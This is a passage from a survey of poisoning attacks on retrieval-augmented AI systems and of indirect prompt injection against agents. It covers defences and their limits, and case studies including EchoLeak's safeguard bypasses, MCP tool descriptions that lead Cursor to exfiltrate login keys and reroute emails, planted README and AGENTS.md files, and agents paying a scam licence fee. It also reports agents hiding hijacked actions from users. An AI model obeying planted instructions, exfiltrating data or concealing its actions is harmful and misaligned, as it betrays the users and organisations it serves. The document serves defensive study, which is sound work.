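In most of these experiments the researchers controlled the whole collection, but *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested the open web. The team chose 56 harmless subjects on which reliable pages were scarce or missing, such as invented terms and absurd claims about real events, and published one false page on each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject.

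The planted page's content or a link to the page appeared in 31% of responses. The figure was 42.3% for pages that the researchers had put on an established site or submitted to Google by hand. These figures imply that the remaining pages, which search engines had to find on their own, almost never appeared. Getting into the search index is therefore the first obstacle for a planted page on the live web, whereas researchers running laboratory tests assume that the page is already indexed.

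When an assistant used or cited a planted page, it included a warning only 26.8% of the time. Sceptical questions lowered the success rate only slightly.

This kind of attack also doesn't require the attacker to guess what users will ask. Guerra and colleagues give the example of someone who praises a made-up supplement in a parents' forum and urges others to look it up. Because the attacker invented the name, they know what people will search for, and no honest page competes with theirs. The results are much weaker evidence about subjects that many reliable sites cover.

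A BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, got a similar result in February 2026 with a post on his own website. The post ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that doesn't exist. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude was not.

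When a model's training didn't cover a subject, it has little besides the source to judge a claim by. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of lies about invented people based on a single report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64%. Both accepted true statements about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they weren't distinguishing true statements from false ones. When the prompt included a note on where the reports came from, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies, even when given ten copies of the report.

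## How can a document collection be screened for planted texts?

One way to keep planted texts out of a collection is to turn away any document whose origin the shop can't confirm.

### Provenance checks at storage

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies code signing, which software companies use to let customers detect tampering, to documents in government question-answering systems. Each document arrives with a record of its source, the time, and a hash (a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters a word). The publisher signs this record with a private key. The software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and rejects the document if the signature is missing or false. It also removes invisible characters and hidden text, and blocks any document that loses more than 20% of its length this way.

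Each source also has a trust score $\tau$, from 1.0 for official legal texts down to 0.1 for unsigned material. At retrieval, the software multiplies this into the similarity score:

$$\mathrm{score}'(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\cdot\tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a planted text with a similarity of 0.92 and a trust score of 0.1 gets a final score of 0.092. It ranks below a refund policy with a similarity of 0.84 and a trust score of 0.8, which gets 0.672.

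Signatures can't stop an insider who holds a valid key, so RAGShield also compares new documents with the existing collection. It flags a document if it is close to an authoritative one but doesn't match it, resembles few other documents, or lies far from the centre of its topic.

Patil tested the system on 500 Natural Questions passages, with 200 questions and 63 planted documents. These are the attack success rates:

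| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider adds an unsigned document | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider forges a signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider adds a signed document | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider also adds false corroboration | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

An insider can still evade the insider checks by editing existing documents, because the checks run only on new ones. When Patil changed one number in each of 20 stored passages, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. Patil suggests keeping a hash of every accepted document and rechecking it, which would expose later edits. The insider checks also depend on a clean starting collection. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the collection was already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% was.

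The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The test used 200 questions and only 8 to 20 planted documents of each kind, which probably explains why the attacks rarely worked even without a defence. The signatures were simulated. Patil also reports no false positives, but that figure appears to cover the 200 questions and not a stream of legitimate new documents. The first insider check would flag a legitimate revision of the refund policy, because the revision would be close to the old policy without matching it.

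Patil also argues that if a share $p$ of the documents carry valid signatures, an outsider's success rate can't exceed $(1-p)$ times the undefended rate. The argument is sound when every document needs a signature, but not when the collection still accepts unsigned ones. With $p = 0.99$, the formula gives a hundredfold reduction, but five unsigned texts aimed at one question could still fill all five retrieved places, however many signed documents there are on other subjects.

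The method takes little computing time, about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question. Persuading publishers to sign their documents is harder, since most government documents don't yet carry signatures, let alone most web pages.

### Removing what makes a planted text rank high

A collection that accepts unsigned text needs checks on the text itself. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two checks that act on the search step. Both are meant to cancel the effect of words an attacker adds to make a document rank high for a question.

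RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of an honest document usually has a vector similar to that of the whole document. It cuts each document into N fragments, computes a vector for each fragment, and averages the vectors in every possible group of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document has ten averaged vectors. RAGPart then runs ten searches, one with each set of vectors, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

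Suppose the attacker's added words fall in two of the five fragments. Of the ten groups, one contains neither bad fragment, six contain one and three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging cancels the effect of a single bad fragment. Under that assumption, the document ranks high in only three of the ten searches and loses the vote. If the software had instead joined the raw text of each group before computing its vector, one bad fragment might have been enough to compromise a group, so nine of the ten groups could have been compromised.

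RAGMask screens passages when a question arrives. It fetches more passages than it needs, hides a few words at a time in each, and recalculates the passage's similarity to the question. If hiding certain words greatly lowers the similarity, RAGMask deletes them and ranks the passage again.

The researchers tested RAGPart and RAGMask with four retrievers on 2.7 million Natural Questions passages and 57,638 financial documents. For each of 512 questions, they took three random, irrelevant documents and altered them so that the system would fetch them. Both methods made the system fetch the altered documents less often, for all four kinds of alteration. RAGPart was slightly better at this, while RAGMask kept more of the unaltered documents in the results. The tests measured only what the system fetched, not what a model then answered.

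A simpler screen failed against two of the four alterations. It flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The Natural Questions documents had a perplexity of 143 before any alteration. Adding odd tokens tuned to the Contriever retriever raised it to 989, which is easy to detect. But adding a copy of the question lowered it to 119, and a fluent rewrite lowered it to 74, so these planted texts looked more normal than the unaltered documents.

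RAGPart stores ten vectors per document instead of one when it splits each document into five fragments and combines them in groups of three. It does most of its computation in advance, whereas RAGMask runs the embedding model many more times for each question. Both should still take less compute than extra calls to a large language model.

Neither method can catch a false document that is relevant without added words. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Berlin is the capital of France. It ranks high for a question about France's capital because it is on topic, and it contains no added words to remove. The false 24-hour refund page would get through in the same way. The tests favoured the defences because the researchers started from irrelevant documents, which needed added words to rank at all.

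### Comparing the retrieved passages

A screen that runs after retrieval has only a few passages to examine, so it can examine them more closely. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, a system that uses the reranker many systems already run. It feeds the reranker's internal activations to a classifier, which predicts whether the retrieved set contains a planted passage and which passage it is. CEG-RAG then replaces the suspected passages with others.

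On Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO (real web-search queries), CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned sets, with very few false alarms. It reduced the attack success rate by an average of 88.74%. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that worked 90% of the time would still work about 10% of the time. Reading activations from a reranker that is already running should add little computation. But Moradi and colleagues report results for only one poisoning attack, and a classifier trained on one kind of planted text may miss others.

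*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, a screen that looks for retrieved passages that resemble one another too closely. An attacker who plants several texts for one question usually makes them support the same answer, so their vectors form a tight group. RAGDefender estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted, then picks out that many.

In one example, a user asks for the capital of France and the system fetches four passages. One describes Paris as the heart of France, and the others name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse as the capital. The software sorts the passages into two groups by meaning and finds the most distinctive words in the set, which are "capital", "France" and "city". Because most of the passages (three of the four) contain more than half of these words, the software uses the size of the larger group, three, as its estimate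 of how many passages are planted. It then scores each passage by how often it appears among the most similar pairs. The false passages have similarities of 0.28 to 0.33 with one another, but only 0.10 to 0.14 with the Paris passage. The software drops the three false passages, and the model answers from the Paris passage.

RAGDefender's benefit varied with the RAG design. In Self-RAG, where the model also critiques what it retrieves, the attack success rate fell from 64% to 13% and accuracy rose from 24% to 60%. In BlendedRAG, the attack success rate fell only from 90% to 62%. On questions without an attack, accuracy fell by at most 2%, and RAGDefender kept 97% of the passages that contained the answer. It needs no graphics processor, and in a test with GPT-4o it cost less than a cent, compared with $59 for RobustRAG, a voting method. It behaves inconsistently when the system retrieves more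 than ten passages.

A screen that looks for groups has trouble when only one text is planted. *GuardRAG* (2026), which removes suspicious clusters, shares this limitation and may also remove legitimate passages that agree closely.

### Keeping passages apart inside the model

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes leaving every passage in the prompt but changing how the model processes them. Language models use attention, a mechanism in which each token's internal representation draws on the tokens before it, so a planted passage can distort how the model represents the honest passages that follow.

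Their method, SDAG, blocks attention between passages. Tokens in the refund policy can attend to the system's instructions and to earlier parts of the policy, but not to a planted page. Tokens in the question and the answer can still attend to everything. To check that a planted passage distorts the model's representation of an honest one, the researchers had the model process the two together, then answer from its representation of the honest passage alone. The correct answer was less probable with ordinary attention than with SDAG.

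The main tests used 1,000 questions from each of three sets, with Wikipedia as the collection. The researchers placed the planted passages directly among those the model received, so the results measure only whether the passages changed the answer. This table shows attack success, followed by accuracy, for Llama-8B with five passages:

| Planted passages | Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
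|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 41% / 33% | 68% / 15% |
| 1 | RAGDefender | 33% / 28% | 70% / 10% |
| 1 | SDAG | 17% / 37% | 41% / 23% |
| 1 | Both | 17% / 31% | 50% / 15% |
| 2 | None | 52% / 25% | 77% / 11% |
| 2 | RAGDefender | 19% / 35% | 32% / 21% |
| 2 | SDAG | 39% / 23% | 63% / 13% |
| 2 | Both | 16% / 31% | 28% / 18% |

With one planted passage, RAGDefender lowered accuracy on both datasets and didn't reduce attack success on HotpotQA. It probably removed legitimate passages because there was no group of planted ones to find. With two planted passages, it did far better than SDAG. Defenders can't know in advance how many texts an attacker will plant, so neither method is clearly better. Using both gave the lowest attack success rates against two planted passages, but was less accurate than SDAG alone against one.

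SDAG requires no extra model calls, but it reduces accuracy when there is no attack. On HotpotQA questions with only the correct documents in the prompt, accuracy fell from 78–79% to 71–75% across three models. After brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with attention blocked, accuracy rose to 79–92%. The models with ordinary attention did not receive this fine-tuning, so the results don't show that blocking attention improves answers. SDAG also requires control of the model's internals, so companies that use a hosted commercial model can't add it.

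### Answering separately and voting

SDAG still produces one answer that draws on every passage. In RobustRAG, the method Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, the model answers the question from each passage separately, and software then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer that comes from it, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage.

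The proof is simplest for a plain vote. Suppose the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, and an attacker can replace $m$ passages. The most damaging choice is to replace $m$ passages that support the leader with $m$ that support the runner-up. The leader then has $a-m$ votes and the runner-up $b+m$. The leader still wins if

$$a-m>b+m,\quad\text{or}\quad a-b>2m$$

Replacing a passage that had abstained, or backing a third answer, would help the attacker less.

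Suppose the shop's software retrieves ten passages about refunds. Seven give a deadline of 30 days, two give 14 days, and one doesn't answer the question, so 30 days leads by five. If the attacker can replace two passages, the count is at worst 5 to 4, and 30 days still wins. With three replacements, the count could be 4 to 5, and 30 days loses. The answer is therefore safe for $m = 2$, because the lead of five is more than $2m = 4$, but not for $m = 3$, because it is less than $2m = 6$.

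This guarantee holds whatever the planted texts contain, so it covers attacks not yet invented. It can also be applied to a vote that may already include planted passages. If the software counts seven votes to two and at most two of the passages are planted, the same answer would have won with the passages that the planted ones displaced. The condition is stricter than many real attacks require, because planted texts push out the lowest-ranked passages rather than the ones the attacker would most like to remove.

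But the guarantee covers only a limited number of planted passages. Even if all five retrieved passages agree, their lead of five protects against at most two replacements, and PoisonedRAG's planted texts could fill all five places. The guarantee also protects the leading answer even if it is wrong. If the seven passages repeat last year's deadline, the customer gets the wrong date even though the attacker can't change the answer.

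Real answers also vary in wording, so a program that counts exact matches would treat "30 days" and "thirty days" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues designed two ways to combine free-text answers, one based on keywords and the other on the model's decoding, the step in which it chooses each token.

Calling the model once for every passage takes a lot of compute. Pathmanathan and colleagues add that the method assumes each relevant passage can answer the question alone, and that the search finds many such passages. A question about where a film's director went to university may need one page that names the director and another that covers their education, in which case an answer based on either page alone would not be a useful vote.

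### Cheaper ways to find a consensus

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among groups of passages without asking the model for separate answers. Eight passages, for example, can form 56 different groups of three. The software represents each group by joining its passages' vectors, then finds the group that lies closest to more than half of the others. It averages that group's vectors, giving more weight to passages that better match the question, and the model answers from the average.

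For this to work, groups without a planted passage must be in the majority. With $K$ passages, $\varepsilon$ of them planted, and groups of $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

PRA-RAG's guarantee is much narrower than it might sound. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups of three are clean, so the guarantee's condition holds. With two, only 20 are clean and the condition fails. By comparison, a vote in which all eight passages agree is safe against three replacements.

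Tan and colleagues tested it with one planted passage among eight. These are their results on Natural Questions:

| Model | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| Vicuna-7B | RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
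| Vicuna-7B | PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

RobustRAG and PRA-RAG both cut attack success sharply, but they lowered Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 14 to 19 points on questions without an attack. On Natural Questions, response times averaged 27 seconds for RobustRAG and 6 seconds for PRA-RAG. With 16 passages, PRA-RAG took 68 seconds when it compared every group and about 11 seconds when it compared a random sample of 200 groups.

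The 1% success rate was measured in tests and doesn't follow from the guarantee. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the averaged vector, but a small movement might still change the answer. The limit is also loose, averaging about 1.2 radians (70 degrees) for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions. In another test, with four planted passages among 20, fewer than half of the groups were clean, yet attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time. PRA-RAG probably works this well because these planted passages had unusual vectors. A false page written to resemble the shop's real policy might be harder to separate.

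Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, return to separate answers but replace the vote with a calculation over all the passages together. A language model writes a short answer from each passage, and a second model scores how strongly each pair of answers agrees ($M_{ij}$) or conflicts. From these scores the software works out two costs for each passage. The cost of dropping it, $S_i$, is high if it agrees with the others and ranked well in the search. The cost of keeping it, $F_i$, is high if it contradicts passages that have strong support. The software then sets $y_i$ to 1 for each passage it keeps and 0 for each it drops, so as to minimise

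$$E(y)=\sum_i\big[y_iF_i+(1-y_i)S_i\big]+\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}\,|y_i-y_j|$$

The last term adds a penalty for separating two passages that agree. Trying every combination would be slow for a large set, but the problem is equivalent to splitting a network in two while minimizing the total weight of the links cut. Standard "min-cut" algorithms solve that exactly.

In an invented example, a planted page with the 24-hour deadline ranks first, ahead of two honest pages that say 30 days. The honest pages have an agreement score of 0.9 with each other and 0.05 with the planted page, and each has a conflict score of 0.9 with the planted page. The penalty is about 0.33 for keeping only the honest pages, 0.68 for dropping all three, 1.08 for keeping all three, and 1.62 for keeping only the planted one. The software chooses the lowest penalty, so it removes the planted page even though it ranked first. With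 two planted pages and one honest page, the same calculation removes the honest one.

Chen and colleagues report that RADAR resisted attacks better than earlier defences and gave better answers. It still needs a model call for every passage, which is also what takes up most of the computation in voting.

### When honest passages are not the majority

Voting, PRA-RAG and RADAR all depend on honest passages outnumbering planted ones. In practice, this often isn't true.

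Many questions are answered by only one document, even in large collections, as Zhang and colleagues found for Natural Questions. If only one of ten retrieved passages gives the refund deadline, the correct answer gets one vote, so one planted text can tie the vote and two can win it. The software could decline to answer when the lead is small, but an attacker could then plant one text to make the assistant refuse.

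New events cause a different problem. When the shop shortens its deadline from 30 days to 14, the first page with the new rule is correct but outnumbered by older pages, so a vote would reject it as if it were planted. When a subject is completely new, the attacker may publish before anyone else, so that no other page contradicts the planted text.

RADAR was designed partly for collections that change. It adds its previous answer to the network as if it were another passage, and updates its confidence in that answer by Bayes' rule:

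$$S_{\mathrm{old}}=\frac{\pi L}{\pi L+(1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the earlier confidence in the old answer and $L$ is the average support for it in the new passages. If $\pi$ is 0.9 and $L$ is 0.2, confidence falls to 0.69, so one batch of contrary pages weakens the old answer without overturning it. If $L$ is 0.05 instead, confidence falls to 0.32. This slows a sudden attack but also delays a real correction. If an attacker kept enough false pages online for long enough, they would look much like a real change of policy.

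The assumption also fails when sources copy one another. Ten news sites may carry the same agency report, so one reporter's mistake is counted ten times. An attacker can produce the same effect by rewording one lie ten times. GuardRAG removes duplicates before it compares passages, but a thoroughly reworded copy is harder to recognise.

The defences also treat close agreement between passages differently. A vote counts it as support, whereas RAGDefender can count it as a sign of coordination. If three similar passages say 24 hours and one says 30 days, a vote picks 24 hours, while RAGDefender may remove the three. If those three are genuine, the vote is right and RAGDefender may remove the correct answer. The correct interpretation depends on whether the passages came from independent sources, which often can't be determined from the text alone.

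### What provenance can show about truth

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the document is true, because the signer may have made a mistake, lied, or lost control of the key. In Patil's test, signatures alone made no difference to attacks by insiders. An outdated refund policy would also still carry a valid signature, so the software needs to record when a document stopped applying as well as who signed it.

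A document with a low trust score can still be accurate. A customer's unsigned report that a kettle overheats may be the first accurate warning the shop receives. For legal and medical questions, RAGShield excludes any source with a trust score below 0.8. This threshold would exclude reports from the US Government Accountability Office, which is rated 0.6 on Patil's scale.

Provenance is more useful for counting sources. If the software gives each independent source one vote, however many passages it supplied, then $m$ in the voting formula becomes the number of sources an attacker controls. Ten reworded pages from one account count once, so the attacker would have to take over or invent several sources to gain several votes. This is harder in a company's document system than on the web, where anyone can register ten sites. *ReliabilityRAG*, another defence with a provable guarantee, gives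 priority to documents from more reliable sources. This makes an obscure planted page less influential but increases the damage if an attacker gains control of a trusted source.

Provenance records also help with clean-up after an attack. Once the shop's staff discover the false 24-hour page, they can look up which account added it and check everything else that account uploaded.

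## How have instructions hidden in tool outputs taken over agents?

The false 24-hour page harms a customer only if she believes the answer. An attacker can do harm more directly through an agent that can issue refunds, because text from one tool, such as a ticket or a web page, may lead the agent to misuse another tool.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack, called indirect prompt injection. An attacker can plant instructions on a page for a search to find, send them in an email that an assistant will process, or trick a user into pasting them into a chat. The researchers tried the attack on Bing's GPT-4-based chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built themselves. Bing's sidebar could read the page the user had open, and text on that page invisible to the user still influenced the model.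 The researchers also observed that an attacker may not have to specify every step, because a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps itself.

### From a support ticket to a refund

An indirect injection has four steps: placement, retrieval, interpretation and action. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to summarise the day's support tickets, and the agent has one tool for reading tickets and another for issuing refunds.

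A stranger can plant an instruction using only the shop's public contact form. They submit a ticket that complains about a late parcel and ends by saying that the manager has approved a £200 refund to a new card and that the assistant should now issue it.

The agent retrieves the planted text when it opens the day's tickets. This tool returns every new ticket, so the text is certain to reach the agent, whereas a page planted in a RAG system has to outrank other pages to be retrieved.

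At the interpretation step, the model should treat the last line as a customer's claim and mention it in the summary. The injection succeeds if the model instead takes the line as an order from the manager.

The action is a call to the refund tool. It comes from an agent with permission to issue refunds, so the shop's code pays.

The attack needs all four steps. A model that misread the ticket would do little damage if it had no refund tool. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. An attacker can steal data even if the model has no tool for sending messages. If the model's reply includes an image whose web address contains private data, the user's browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

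### Demonstrations on working products

Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs used the image route against Microsoft 365 Copilot in an attack called EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attack started with an email that anyone outside the company could send. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's material, so it could reach mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats.

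The researchers wrote one long email covering many workplace topics, which made Copilot likely to fetch part of it for a wide range of questions. Once it did, the planted instruction led it to put the most sensitive information in its context into an image address, without the employee having to click anything.

Several safeguards failed in turn. Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through, which read like instructions for the employee and never mentioned an AI. A filter that removed outside links missed a less common way of writing them. The Copilot page could load images only from approved sites, but one of those, a Teams service, would fetch an outside address. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email contained an instruction not to cite it.

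Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

The link filter and the list of approved sites had specific gaps that an engineer could close. The classifier is harder to fix, because a genuine email from the personnel department may also tell its reader to look something up. Ravia therefore proposes a narrower check for text from outside the organisation that makes the model draw on information from inside it. In a post under the same title, Willison noted that similar flaws had already appeared in a dozen products. In his view, the risk arises whenever a system combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

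Planted text can also arrive before an agent has used any tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a developer offers tools through a program called a server. An agent's application connects to the server and receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The application puts this list into the prompt so that the model can choose a tool, which means that whoever runs the server writes part of the prompt.

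Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) describes a test server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's settings file and private login key, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor, a popular coding agent, had access to both files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor first showed the user an approval dialog, but the dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the call appeared only to add two numbers.

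In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted email server. The calculator's description now included an instruction to send all emails to a particular address. The agent sent them there even when the user named a different recipient, and didn't mention the change. The attack worked without the agent having to use the calculator.

Invariant Labs recommended that applications show users the full tool description, keep servers apart, and check that a description hasn't changed since the user approved it. The last check matters because a server can replace a harmless description after approval. The company didn't announce a fix, but ten days later it released a scanner for both problems, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

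Recording an approved version of a plugin helps only if the software checks that the files it installs match that version. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed that four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, fetched the approved version but never verified that the resulting files matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). This flaw could defeat a defence against prompt injection, although it isn't a prompt injection itself.

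Coding agents are attractive targets because they read strangers' files and run commands. The AI Now Institute built an attack in which the user only had to ask an agent to assess an outside code library. Instructions spread across the library's files then led the agent to run the attacker's code.

The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack of this kind through a README, the text file that introduces most code projects. The file recommends running a security script before submitting changes. When a user asks for security testing, the agent treats the script as part of the job and runs it on the user's computer without asking for approval. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder when it finds certain settings files there, and Anthropic had shipped three patches in six months against attacks through such files. Neither measure helped here because the attack used an ordinary README,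 which didn't trigger the question.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can take over agents this way. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a report a day on flaws of this kind. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ten products he had covered by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. In the summer of 2026, Tenet Security (Muncaster, 2026, *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*) and Mozilla's 0DIN team (eWeek, 2026, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*) demonstrated new attacks on coding agents.

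### Attempts in the wild

Evidence of attempts by real attackers is scarcer but growing. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Mascellino (2026) covered on 6 July, describes two campaigns on the open web.

One attack used a website posing as the documentation for a Python code library. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it. In text outside the visible area, repeated in data meant for search engines, the attacker claimed that the agent had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency and then produced a fake key. It showed the same payment options to human visitors. Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten projects, each of which linked to a similar site.

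To test the trick, Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit to block the payment, so the result depended on the models' own judgement. A deployed agent with a limit or an approval step might have stopped before paying.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and hid text telling models to rank the fake site first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

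Zscaler's products now detect the malicious pages. Amit Banker, the company's director of security research, told SC Media that users should require human approval for every payment (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*).

On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that it had found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder, as David (2026) recounts in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. Developers use AGENTS.md files to give coding agents standing instructions, and an agent reads the file when it starts work in a folder. The planted file told the agent to install a code package already known to be malicious. An installed package can run code with the developer's permissions, so it might have reached anything the developer could access.

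Forever says that it stopped the agent before any code ran. Similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code in the company's own tests. An instruction detector would help little here, because the file is meant to contain instructions. Nothing checked who wrote the file, and even Forever couldn't determine how it had reached the folder. David advises developers never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control.

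Attackers have also used marketplaces. During a security audit on 1 February 2026, Levi found nine malicious "skills", packages that give agents new abilities, on the ClawdHub marketplace. One attacker had published all nine, and they had about 6,880 downloads. The download count doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions, or whether anyone lost anything.

Closed criminal forums sell tools for writing injections from about $150 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the July 2026 research behind Underhill's August article *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an agent that summarises the week's meetings may read the instructions. The malware scanners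 on VirusTotal did not flag a sample PDF, which contained only text and no harmful code.

These advertisements show that sellers expect a market, but they don't show that buyers succeed. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would read the part of the PDF where one tool places its text. It says the vast majority of reports still come from researchers rather than real attacks, and suggests that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people works so well. One real case it cites, from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, is a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an automated advertising reviewer to approve it.

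### Confirmed losses

None of these cases includes a confirmed loss. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, lists financial losses from the campaigns that Zscaler found, but Zscaler's evidence doesn't support this. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The four models that paid were in a sandbox with no real money.

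Losses may still have occurred without anyone reporting them. Banker suspects that the attacker chose small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A victim might not notice a $3 charge for a software licence, particularly if the agent then completed the task.

### When the agent also returns to the user's task

The shop's agent could issue the £200 refund and then tell the manager, "I've summarised the tickets and issued the refund you approved." The manager would know at once that something was wrong. But the agent could also issue the refund, return to the tickets and reply with only the summary. An ordinary attack success rate counts both outcomes as successful attacks.

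Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, separated them. They call a successful attack overt if the agent's final reply reveals it and covert if the reply doesn't, so that

$$\text{attack success rate}=\text{covert success rate}+\text{overt success rate}$$

Their tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. They ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task on four models. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each final reply revealed the attack.

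Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 successful attacks made with existing methods. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent stopped working after the attacker's task and wrote its reply. In 68% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task first. They attribute the difference to the agent's final reply, which tends to describe whatever the agent did last. An agent can therefore conceal an attack without intending to deceive.

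They then designed an attack that asks the agent to resume the user's task afterwards. The table compares it with the existing attack that was best at staying hidden, and shows the effect of adding Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's task. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the covert success rate.

| Model | Existing attack | New attack | New attack with Task Shield |
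|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% / 29.7% | 55.4% / 36.0% | 11.2% / 10.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% / 11.8% | 32.5% / 23.8% | 5.2% / 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% / 9.8% | 38.5% / 17.9% | 4.0% / 3.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41.8% / 34.7% | 47.8% / 38.5% | 20.2% / 17.9% |

In each of the four models, at least half of the existing attack's successes were covert. The new attack raised the covert success rate in all four, but in three of them this was because more attacks succeeded overall. In Qwen, for example, the covert share of successes fell from 79% to 65%.

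A cleaner test of the explanation added only the request to resume the user's task to other attacks. With one method that imitates the markers between speakers, the success rate against Llama rose from 32.1% to 37.5%, while the covert rate rose from 2.6% to 26.3%. Most of that attack's successes were hidden after the change, whereas nearly all had been visible before it.

Task Shield stopped most attacks, but depending on the model, 74 to 96% of those that got past it were covert. One possible reason is that a call which looks like part of the user's task is both more likely to pass the check and easier for the judge to overlook in the reply.

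The covert rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge had instructions to choose "covert" when a detail in the reply could plausibly belong to the user's task. Lee and colleagues checked the judge against both a second model and people, and report good agreement, though people didn't check every defence. The study covers single requests to agents whose users see only the final reply. All four models are older and weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

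A reply that hides the attack can still get the user's task wrong. Qwen completed 90% of the users' tasks correctly with no attack and 35% under the new attack, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 70% to 34%. Some users would have noticed the wrong answer, but they might have put it down to an ordinary mistake and not looked for an unauthorised payment.

### Relying on users to notice

Even a reply that openly reports what the agent did comes too late to prevent the damage, because the agent writes it after acting. The manager who reads about the refund can try to reverse it, but someone whose login key was sent to an attacker can only replace the key, which may already have been used.

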